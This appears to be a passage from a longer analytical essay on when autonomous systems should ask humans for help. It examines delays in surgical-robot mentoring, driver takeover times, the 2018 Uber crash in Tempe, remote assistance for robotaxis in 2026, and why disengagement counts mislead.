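The theory assumes that the mentor answers within the same time step, before anything changes, but a bleeding patient gets worse while the robot waits. Suppose the robot's next action carries a 3 per cent risk of serious harm and the surgeon's action would carry a 1 per cent risk. If each second of waiting adds 0.1 percentage points, asking for help reduces the overall risk as long as the surgeon takes over within 20 seconds. That limit falls to two seconds if each second adds a full point.

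The guarantee also no longer holds if each query does a fixed amount of harm. In the brightness example, the agent made about 1,280 queries in 10,000 steps and about 1,020,000 in 100 million. If every wait lowered the chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points, the waits would add about 0.13 to the total regret in the shorter run and about 102 in the longer one. The share of steps with a query would still fall, but the total regret would no longer go to zero.

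The SRT-H experiments used dead tissue and Huang and colleagues used synthetic tissue, so neither can show how much harm waiting for the surgeon does. An experiment on anaesthetized animals could, if it were approved. Researchers would start a controlled bleed, randomly vary the delay before the surgeon takes over, and measure the blood loss. They would need to repeat this for different kinds of bleeding and different ways of pausing, because an average across all of them could hide cases where even a short wait is dangerous.

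### What the camera leaves out

Moving the camera from a fixed position to the instrument doubled the share of failures that Huang and colleagues' method detected. An ordinary operation may not allow a camera on the instrument, and no camera directly shows how hard an instrument is pulling or what lies behind the tissue. The surgeon also knows the patient's history and what the anaesthetist has just said. If her choice depends on any of this, the robot has the same problem as a robot whose camera can't detect a wet floor.

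A trial could measure the gap by recording surgeons' decisions in the operating room and later showing other surgeons only what the robot had received. If the second group chooses differently, some of the difference may be ordinary disagreement between surgeons. The trial could estimate that part by giving a third group the full information. Comparing the third group's decisions with the original ones would also test whether surgeons are consistent enough to count as one mentor with a fixed policy.

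### Judging the robot by what happens

Testing a surgical policy by how closely it reproduces a surgeon's recorded movements endangers nobody, but Yee and colleagues found that it can be misleading. As they let more of their image network adapt to the recordings, its average error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, while the share of simulated runs in which the robot strained dangerously against the trocar, the tube through which an instrument enters the body, rose from 6 to 69 per cent.

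The later stages of a trial therefore have to put the robot in control, with a surgeon ready to take over. They should count the robot's requests for help and the dangerous moments when it failed to ask, and record the results of the operations. If the surgeon steps in before the robot asks, blinded reviewers would have to judge whether it should have called her. Such a trial would need about 3,000 operations without a serious error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000. If a tenth of patients have unusual anatomy, only about 300 of those operations would involve it, which would show only that the rate for those patients is below about 1 in 100.

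## Backup drivers and remote assistants

A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres every second, so unlike a surgical robot, it can't hold still while it waits for help. Companies that run automated cars use human backup in three ways. A *safety driver* sits at the wheel of a test car and watches the road throughout. In a *conditionally automated* car, the driver may read or watch a video until the car sends a *takeover request*. A *remote assistant* works in an operations centre and advises a car that has nobody at the wheel.

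| | Who has to notice the problem | Time to respond | What the car does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The driver | Sometimes only a second or two | Drives on |
| Driver on request | The car | Several seconds | Drives on, perhaps more slowly |
| Remote assistant | The car | Seconds or minutes | Slows, stops or drives on by itself |

Only the second and third arrangements depend on the car asking for help. A safety driver has to watch and step in without being asked.

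### How long a takeover takes

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Records of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers give averages of 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, perhaps because those drivers were already watching the road.

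Drivers are slower to take over from the car in dense traffic. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds on a nearly empty road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than half a second, and older drivers were about as fast as young ones. In another experiment, where the drivers were reading and nothing was urgent, young drivers took 3.61 seconds and older drivers took 4.33.

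The average takeover time is a poor guide to how long a car should allow, because some drivers take much longer than most. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) gives 7 seconds as a widely cited allowance. The dense-traffic times above had a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. If they follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, about 11,000 in a million takeovers would take more than 7 seconds and about 350 would take more than 10. A driver who has dozed off will take longer than these volunteers did.

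A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres during a ten-second takeover, so it must request help at least that far before the danger. The driver only then starts to act, and braking hard to a stop, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 64 metres.

| Time to first input | Distance covered | Distance including the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds | 82 m | 146 m |
| 7 seconds | 210 m | 274 m |
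| 10 seconds | 300 m | 364 m |
| 19.79 seconds | 594 m | 658 m |

A radar with a range of 180 metres, like the one on the Uber test car described below, covers the next 6 seconds of travel at this speed. A car with such a radar can't give ten seconds' notice of an obstacle it has just detected, only of things identified in advance, such as the end of its mapped area.

Liang and colleagues report that asking very early brings little further improvement in safety, and that drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. They propose predicting how long a particular driver will need in a given situation and adding a buffer, which would require the car to have a model of its driver as well as of the road.

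### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. Its report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives this sequence:

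| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected the pedestrian, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | The system placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system recognized an emergency and held back its brakes for one second, without an alert |
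| 0.2 | An alert sounded as the system began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver began to steer |

The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Whenever the system changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. It was not designed to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking violently at false alarms, and relied on the driver to handle real emergencies.

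The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and she looked down again from about 6 seconds until 1 second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the typical loss of attention when people supervise a system and rarely have to intervene. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

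However, about 19 minutes earlier, the car had alerted her that the system was disengaging, and she took the controls 3 seconds later. If it had alerted her when it first detected the pedestrian and she had responded as quickly, she would have had 2.6 seconds left and been about 50 metres from the pedestrian. Hard braking from 45 mph takes about 29 metres, so she could have stopped in time. An alert 4.2 seconds before the impact would have been too late for her to stop, but could have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph.

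The car's classification of the pedestrian kept changing. This would have been a reasonable signal, but no rule made the car ask for help in response. The road was very familiar, so a measure of familiarity based on location would have missed the danger.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact, too late for a driver who needs 3 seconds. The automatic brakes avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

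Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, according to Fortune (2019). It later restored the second person and began to monitor drivers' attention in real time. Uber also told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. If so, software that could brake without human help was a better remedy here than more human supervision.

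### Remote assistance in 2026

Seven companies described their remote assistance in letters to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026: Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven refused to disclose how often people help the vehicles, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an analysis of the letters by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

Waymo's staffing sets only a loose upper limit on how often its cars get help from remote assistants. According to Waymo's letter, about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. Together they work 11,760 hours a week, during which the cars drive about 4 million miles. If each answer took 30 seconds and no assistant was ever idle, they could give 1.4 million answers a week, or about one for every 3 miles, but the true rate could be a hundredth of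 that.

According to the letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the assistant's thinking time. Waymo's cars also ask for help in ambiguous situations that they could handle alone, and they resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Asking early is a sensible way to deal with delay, since a car loses nothing if it turns out not to need the answer, but it means that a request doesn't always show that the car needed help.

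Markey's office pays most attention to transmission delay. Most of the companies report an average one-way delay between 100 and 300 milliseconds. The office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but knows of no such limit for remote advice. At 30 metres a second, a car covers 7.5 metres in the 250 milliseconds that Waymo reports for its assistants abroad. If the assistant then takes five seconds to answer, the car covers another 150 metres. Unless the car has stopped, the time the assistant takes to answer therefore matters far more than the transmission delay.

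Companies' vehicles differ somewhat in what they do when no answer comes. Aurora's driverless trucks are designed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a very low speed before they ask, and come to a controlled stop if the connection fails. If advice doesn't solve the problem, the company may send someone to the vehicle. Zoox monitors how busy its assistants are and can take cars out of service when there are too few assistants.

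### Who has the last word

Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that the company's remote assistants give guidance and do not drive the cars (SFist, *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines*, 2026). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but says in its letter that nobody has used it outside training. Tesla allows its operators, as a last resort, to take direct control of a stationary or nearly stationary car and drive it at up to 10 mph.

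In general, though, the vehicle may reject the advice. This protects it against advice that is out of date by the time it arrives. If a cyclist has entered the proposed path, for example, the car's sensors should detect that before the assistant does. The protection is weaker when the advice is wrong about something the car's software couldn't interpret without help, because that same software has to decide whether to reject the advice. According to Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information.

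Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the real question is whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe. That seems right, since whether the car would have passed the bus without the assistant's help matters more than whether a company calls that help "advice" or "driving".

A stopped car can also endanger people outside it. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports public scrutiny of self-driving cars after traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during power outages. An outage may also make many cars ask for help at once. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency services.

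Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that he asked federal safety officials to investigate the practice and planned a bill with rules on delay, reporting, and assistants' location and qualifications. California already has training requirements for remote assistants, and Zoox says it meets them.

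### What disengagement counts measure

A *disengagement* is a switch from automated to manual driving. Companies and journalists often treat a fall in disengagements per mile as evidence that a car needs less help, which would be the practical counterpart of self-sufficiency. But the count combines different kinds of events. In the Uber car, the driver could disengage the system by steering, braking or accelerating. The system could also disengage itself, either after an early alert, as when the car was about to leave its mapped area, or suddenly after a fault, even one that only affected data recording.

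A disengagement that the system announces resembles a query. One that the driver starts unprompted may mean that the car should have asked for help and didn't. If the number of disengagements falls, the car may have learned, or its drivers may have become less attentive. The last 20 minutes of the Tempe drive contained two disengagements, one that the system announced and one when the driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact. The count leaves out the five seconds in which the car should have asked for help.

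A car's disengagement rate can also fall because of a change in where it drives. Suppose a car disengages 10 times per 1,000 miles in the city and once per 1,000 miles on motorways. Even if it never improves, its overall rate will fall if it drives a larger share of its miles on motorways.

| | City miles | Motorway miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 9,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.1 |
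| Second year | 1,000 | 9,000 | 19 | 1.9 |

The rate drops by 79 per cent although the car has learned nothing.

Remote assistance makes the count even less informative. The automated system keeps control while it receives advice, so a car could ask for help on every trip without once switching to manual driving. Requests would have to be counted separately, and there is little public evidence about them. Waymo says that improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile but gives no figure. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent in 2026, but these percentages aren't enough to tell whether interactions became less frequent. For example, if there were 100 interactions per 1,000 miles in 2022, 90 of them would have been about obstacles. The total in 2026 would be about 11 if the other 10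 stayed constant, but still 100 if they rose to 94.

Even a real fall in requests would be an improvement only if the car wasn't making more mistakes on its own. A useful report would give the number of requests per mile for each type of road, the share of requests that people answered, and the number of dangerous events that happened without a request beforehand.

### An answer to a question from 150 metres back

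The theorems assume that the mentor answers immediately. A car that makes ten decisions a second and waits five seconds for an answer has to make 50 decisions without it, in states that it has just rated as unfamiliar. The bound on the loss from a wrong action does not apply to these decisions, because no stored answer is for a state close enough to the current one.

The answer is also out of date when it arrives, though local generalization limits the harm. Suppose L is 0.01 percentage points per metre, counting only the car's own movement. An answer that arrives after the car has travelled 150 metres can then reduce safety by 1.5 percentage points, while the delay does no harm if the car is parked. As with the bleeding patient, this loss recurs with every late answer, so the guarantee no longer holds.

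Stopping before asking comes closest to restoring the assumption, but the car must then know how to stop safely in a place it otherwise finds unfamiliar, and the theorems don't provide that knowledge. The car could instead apply the familiarity test to the state it expects to be in ten seconds from now. That could work for roadworks marked on a map, but the car would also have to predict how the people around it will move, which Uber's system failed to do.

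No rule for when to ask will help with hazards that appear with less warning than a person needs. Waymo's letter says that its requests are not designed for avoiding collisions, which the car has to do by itself. Its main evidence that the car can do so is that, by Waymo's own count, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse over 127 million miles than human drivers in the same areas. That figure covers the car and its assistants together, so it doesn't show how many crashes the assistants helped to prevent or cause.
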